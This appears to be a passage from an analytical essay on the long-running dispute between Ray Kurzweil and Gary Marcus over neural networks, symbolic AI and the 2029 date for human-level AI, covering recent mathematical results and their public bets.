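Smart Reply also departs from Kurzweil's theory by largely ignoring the order of words beyond short phrases, whereas his book treats memories as sequences. The team's partial defense was a preliminary experiment in which a second network could usually rebuild a sentence from its summed vectors, so most of the information about order had survived. But the result shows how much short phrases reveal about a sentence, and the brain may not store sentences that way.

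Kurzweil conceded that the mathematics differed from that in his book. Yoav Goldberg, a specialist in language processing at Bar-Ilan University, found the analogy with the brain too loose to mean much. He seems right, because many programs have layers, and two layers chosen by engineers, with no downward signals, have little in common with a brain-like hierarchy that builds itself.

### Language models and mathematical proofs

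Large language models are a much harder test for Marcus. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further on people's ratings and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Several of Marcus's statements from November 2012 no longer hold. Networks now recognize objects very well, so his word "dismal" is out of date. Language models can explain which symptoms a disease causes and why, use the word "sibling" correctly, describe what everyday objects are for, and carry a logical argument through many steps. Marcus described the systems of 2012 fairly accurately, but he mistook some of their failings, which networks have since overcome, for limits of the method.

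Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI released new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

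Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it vindicated neural networks working alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude had relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a human-written library of more than two million lines of mathematics in Lean. Both are symbolic, and few other fields have anything like them. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but changed little outside chess.

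The comparison with Deep Blue is unconvincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software, translates and answers medical questions. Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Lean can reject a bad step with certainty, which lets a model try many ideas and keep those that work, but no equivalent tool exists for checking a business plan or a diagnosis. Marcus was also right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though guidance seems to have mattered less for OpenAI's release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had mostly received a single prompt for each problem.

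It is harder to say how much the successes depend on Lean. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. He wrote that the model might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, give a partial answer. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with a system that wrote most of its proofs in Lean. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Lean is clearly useful, but the 2025 models could reason at that level without it, even if checkable problems helped to train them.

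Marcus made a broader claim about commercial products at a software conference in 2026, saying that the big companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarizes the talk. His claim is true if ordinary code around a network makes a system symbolic, but by that standard every AI product has always been a hybrid, because, as Marcus wrote in 2018, virtually all the world's software runs on symbols. A more useful standard would be whether symbolic parts do some of the reasoning. Lean meets it, and so does a program that tests a model's code and sends back the errors.

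A narrower example supports Marcus's case better. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) discussed OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 63%, or 99% with different software connecting it to the games. As it played, it wrote compact symbolic notes on where things were and what each control did. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", though he said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

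Hinton's side can claim the same result, since a neural network learned to produce those notes. Marcus can answer that he never required engineers to write the symbols by hand. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he accepted networks that carry out symbolic operations and objected only to theories that do without them. This answer is consistent, but it makes his position easier to defend and less informative. If any network that reasons well counts as symbolic inside, no successful network could be evidence against him. Engineers care about whether they have to build in the symbolic machinery, and on that question the evidence has moved against Marcus, because networks have learned a good deal of it from data.

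Adding symbolic parts can still help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. It solved about 13% of the public puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it solved about 32%, more than either did alone. The low cost is impressive, but a small program's gains may not carry over to the largest models.

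The most likely path to human-level AI therefore looks like a large learned network that uses symbolic tools where exactness matters. Kurzweil and Marcus both proposed something close to this in 2012, but they disagreed about how much the network could do by itself. Kurzweil has been closer to right on that question. Marcus has not changed his view of the networks themselves. In 2012 he compared deep learning to a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, and in *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* he wrote that the field was still "mostly chasing ladders to the moon".

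### What the machines reveal about the brain

Le and colleagues concluded from their face unit only that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance. Their result doesn't show that babies actually learn this way. Psychologists have found that newborns, some only minutes old, turn to follow a face-like pattern more than a scrambled one, so babies seem to start with some help that the network didn't have.

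Language models differ from children even more. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train the largest models on trillions. The models show that a general learning method can pick up grammar from enough text. But children learn grammar from thousands of times fewer words, and they may need the built-in expectations that Chomsky and Spelke describe to do so.

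The models don't follow Kurzweil's blueprint either. They have repeated layers and make predictions, as his theory requires. But a typical language model lets each word draw directly on any earlier word in the passage, and it has no higher-level recognizers that lower the thresholds of lower-level ones. Its designers train it by calculating how each connection contributed to an error, not with a genetic algorithm.

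Researchers can compare such models with brains directly, which is closer to the kind of test Marcus wanted from Kurzweil. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 43 language models as they processed sentences and used it to predict the brain responses of people who had read or heard the same sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict the brain responses better. This is some evidence that the brain predicts language too. It is little evidence for or against Kurzweil's 300 million recognizers, because a model can match the brain's responses without having the brain's circuits.

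## The dispute over 2029

Marcus's 2012 review gave no view on Kurzweil's prediction that machines would reach the human level by 2029. The two men argued over dates later, in essays, a podcast and a 2024 exchange, and both have made bets that could help settle the argument.

### From cheaper computing to a date

Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He bases the date on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that the price-performance of information technology grows exponentially and predictably. For computers, price-performance means the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he said this number had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

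The best-known part of this trend is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a 2005 review, the economist John Quiggin called it the key to Kurzweil's whole argument. He republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). Kurzweil replies to worries about the end of Moore's Law by pointing out that the trend is older than the chip. He told Science Friday that relays, separate transistors and integrated circuits had all followed the same trend.

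He also thinks that people underestimate this kind of growth because they expect it to be linear. Thirty steps of one add up to 30, but thirty doublings multiply the starting amount by more than a billion:

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

To get a date from the trend, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computing a mind requires. *How to Create a Mind* put it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, when an ordinary desktop computer managed 10¹⁰. The number of doublings needed to close that gap is:

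log₂(10¹⁴ / 10¹⁰) ≈ 13.3

A desktop would match a brain in 2025 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, and in 2032 if it doubled every year and a half. Kurzweil's 2029 falls between the two. On Science Friday he gave a different requirement for matching a brain, about a trillion (10¹²) calculations per second. If both figures describe a whole brain, the hundredfold difference between them amounts to nearly seven doublings, or about ten years at the slower rate. The rough forecast is therefore fairly robust to an error of that size, but a possible ten-year shift is also a good reason not to name a single year.

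This arithmetic covers only hardware. Kurzweil also has to assume that by the time the hardware is cheap enough, somebody will know what program to run on it. Marcus (2015) questioned this assumption in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*. He listed three things that might produce thinking machines: faster computers, better learning algorithms with more data, or an understanding of what evolution built into the human brain. He thought Kurzweil was relying on faster computers, and asked how many doublings would be enough. Marcus himself thought understanding the brain was the most promising route.

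That was a little unfair to Kurzweil, who had left a decade for the software. His 1999 schedule had a $4,000 computer matching a brain in 2019 and machines routinely passing for human in 2029. LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates* quotes him arguing that software improves too, so the total gain is the hardware gain times the software gain. But efficiency gains can be measured only for tasks that programs can already do, so they can't be used to predict when a program will first do something new.

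Developments since 2015 have favored Kurzweil in this argument. Marcus complained that year that no AI system could write a passable essay for a freshman composition class or pass an eighth-grade science exam. Language models now do both easily. Their developers achieved this with more computing, more data and better learning algorithms, without discovering what evolution had done.

Kurzweil also appeals to his record. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s about 2009 were correct, and he admitted he was wrong about self-driving cars. But he graded the predictions himself, and when the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, they judged fewer than half of them true. Some of his predictions for later years were far off, such as his 1999 prediction that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019. His record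 is a reason to take his views on computing seriously, but it offers less support for a forecast about minds.

Kurzweil uses the same trend to predict a transformation in 2045 that he calls the Singularity, when people will have multiplied their capacity for thinking a billionfold by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion, or why the changes he expects in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The 2029 forecast uses a more natural threshold, the abilities of a human being.

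### An argument with a recording

Marcus set out his objections at length in *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, a StarTalk podcast released on 4 March 2016. In the studio, he commented on clips from an earlier interview with Kurzweil by the host, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, so Kurzweil had no chance to answer. According to StarTalk's *SEASON PREMIERE* (2016), Tyson had been one of Kurzweil's biggest skeptics, but the interview won his respect because Kurzweil based his forecasts on calculation, not instinct.

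Marcus thought that the calculations gave "false precision". He said a scientist would give a range, but Kurzweil named exactly 2029, just as he gave the number of modules in the brain as 300 million. When Marcus said that uploading a brain to a computer might be 50, 100 or 200 years away, the hosts teased him about his "weasely error bars". He compared the uncertainty to waiting for the cable guy, saying that it is misleading to promise four o'clock when nobody knows when he will come.

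Both sides had a point. Kurzweil's forecast is easier to test, because anyone can check his date in 2030, while it would take two centuries to prove Marcus's range wrong. But Kurzweil's own figures give a spread of at least seven years, and he could state that spread without abandoning the forecast.

Marcus agreed that hardware had improved exponentially, though he called this a trend and not a law. Chess programs had also improved exponentially, but he argued that general intelligence had not. His example was ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that played a therapist by turning typed statements into questions. If someone typed that they were feeling unwell, it asked why. Half a century later, Apple's assistant Siri could find the nearest Starbucks, but Marcus called it "just as fake as Eliza". Apple added new topics with each software release, but Marcus said he would have taken his three-year-old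 to a neurologist if he had learned to talk one topic at a time.

Tyson said Kurzweil had complained to him that whenever a new kind of AI appears, people say it isn't really AI, even if it would have amazed anyone a few decades earlier. Marcus said AI researchers had a right to complain about this, but that general-purpose AI still hadn't made much progress.

This was a reasonable answer in 2016, when Siri was the example. It doesn't apply to current language models, which can talk about almost anything without a programmer adding each topic, so Kurzweil's complaint is more convincing now. Marcus had extrapolated from fifty years of slow progress, and his projection failed within a decade.

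Marcus and Kurzweil disagreed less about the future than it seemed. Marcus said that what Kurzweil expected in 20 years might take 50, but that the world would be different once it happened.

### The misread interview

Eight years later, Marcus thought Kurzweil had begun to retreat. On 13 June 2024, *Wired* published an interview in which Steven Levy asked Kurzweil how we would know that AGI had arrived. Kurzweil said that ChatGPT's poems were not bad but not up to the best human poets, and that he was unsure whether AI would reach that level by 2029. Mind Matters' *Is It Sinking In?* quotes him as adding, "If it's not happening by then, it'll happen by 2032."

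Two days later, in *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*, Marcus (2024) wrote that Kurzweil had pushed back his date for the first time and seemed to have changed the standard for AGI from general intelligence to first-rate poetry.

Kurzweil emailed Marcus on 22 June to say that he had not revised or redefined his prediction. He still expected AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can" by 2029. He said that matching the best poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus put the correction at the top of his essay and also published it in a separate post. There, Marcus (2024) praised Kurzweil for standing by his position and repeated his own prediction that AGI would not arrive by 2029. At the TED conference, the two had talked about holding a public debate, and Marcus still hoped for one.

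Marcus's mistake was understandable, because Levy had asked about AGI and Kurzweil had replied with a date. But Kurzweil's explanation is consistent, because very few educated people can write like the best poets. The dispute also depends heavily on the definition of AGI, and Kurzweil has used several.

| When | What Kurzweil expected by 2029 |
|---|---|
| 1999, repeated on StarTalk in 2016 | All the intellectual and emotional capabilities of humans |
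| 2002 | A computer that passes the Turing test |
| 2017 | Human-level language |
| 2024 | Any cognitive task an educated human can do |
| TWiT interview | What experts in every field can do, all at once |

These are quite different targets. Current models arguably have human-level language already. No human has ever met the standard in the TWiT interview, and emotional capability is hard to test. Kurzweil is right that his date has not moved, but AI could meet one of these descriptions in 2029 and fail another, and both men could then claim to have been right. A bet avoids that problem by fixing the wording in advance.

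### The Turing test bet

Kurzweil made his bet in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

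Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges hold typed conversations with people and with a computer, and the computer passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing left out many details, such as how long the conversations should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions before the end of 2029:

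- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, for a median of 3, while the three people have medians of 4, 2 and 1. The computer meets the ranking condition because it ranked as more human than two of the people, and it doesn't have to outrank all three.

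These rules are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed one, but Kurzweil was unimpressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript of a conversation with it and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much better result. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, and people who chatted for five minutes with both the model and a person picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

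A five-minute conversation is a much weaker test than two hours with a prepared judge, and Kurzweil does not seem to have claimed victory. But he has a good chance of winning. Forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, put the probability at 85% in September 2025. A win would show that a machine can imitate a person in conversation, which is less than Kurzweil promised in 2024.

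### Marcus's bets

Marcus prefers tests of specific abilities. In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, the same year as Kurzweil's forecast. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, describe how the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and others raised the total to $500,000. To win, Musk would have needed AI to do three of five things:

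- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

Musk never replied to Marcus's offer of a bet, which Marcus might have lost. By late 2026 AI could answer searching questions about novels and was very good at translating mathematical proofs into a form that could be checked. The film and coding tasks were within reach, with three years left, and only the cooking task looked distant.

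Marcus did better against Musk's later predictions. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him to bet $1 million. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk did not respond, and the prediction failed.

Marcus finally found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, at a reasonable cost for each, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the result,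 so the following summary of where the tasks stood in late 2026 is a rough estimate.

| Task | Could AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Probably close |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably yes |
| Write biographies and obituaries fit for *The New York Times*, with no obvious inventions | Good prose, but not reliably accurate |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Close |
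| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Good arguments, but not reliably accurate |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Long programs yes, reliably bug-free no |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No sign of it yet |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No sign of it yet |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, in mathematics |
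| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Probably yes |

Marcus (2026) was harsher in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, putting the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero" on 2 September. Even then, this underestimated AI's progress on the task involving novels. He also wrote it before GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and OpenAI's mathematical papers. Those papers are better candidates for the discovery task than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which needed more human guidance, though the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. For proof conversion, the suggested test in the bet's revised rules is for AI to succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

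Marcus is still more likely to win. If AI fails at the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight other tasks, including the three that demand near-perfect accuracy. Brundage risked $20,000 to gain $2,000, which makes sense only if he was at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But forecasts on the same page gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

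A win for Marcus would be weak evidence against Kurzweil's forecast. The bet's deadline is two years earlier than Kurzweil's, and the bettors themselves say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans. Most educated people could not write a prize-winning novel, so a machine could meet Kurzweil's 2024 definition and still lose the bet for Brundage.

### Where they stand now

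Kurzweil has stood by his 2029 prediction. He told TWiT that AI had not yet matched experts in every field but was on track to do so by then.

Marcus made his latest prediction in Dubai in December 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports him saying that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems are unreliable and lack deep understanding. Kurzweil could agree about 2027, but the two disagree about 2028 and 2029, for which Marcus's 2024 prediction still stands.

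Quiggin is more skeptical than either. He wrote in October 2026 that superhuman AI is 20 years away, "like fusion power". He probably doesn't mean the 20 years literally, because people have been saying since the 1950s that fusion is a few decades away. A literal reading would give 2046, only a year after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.
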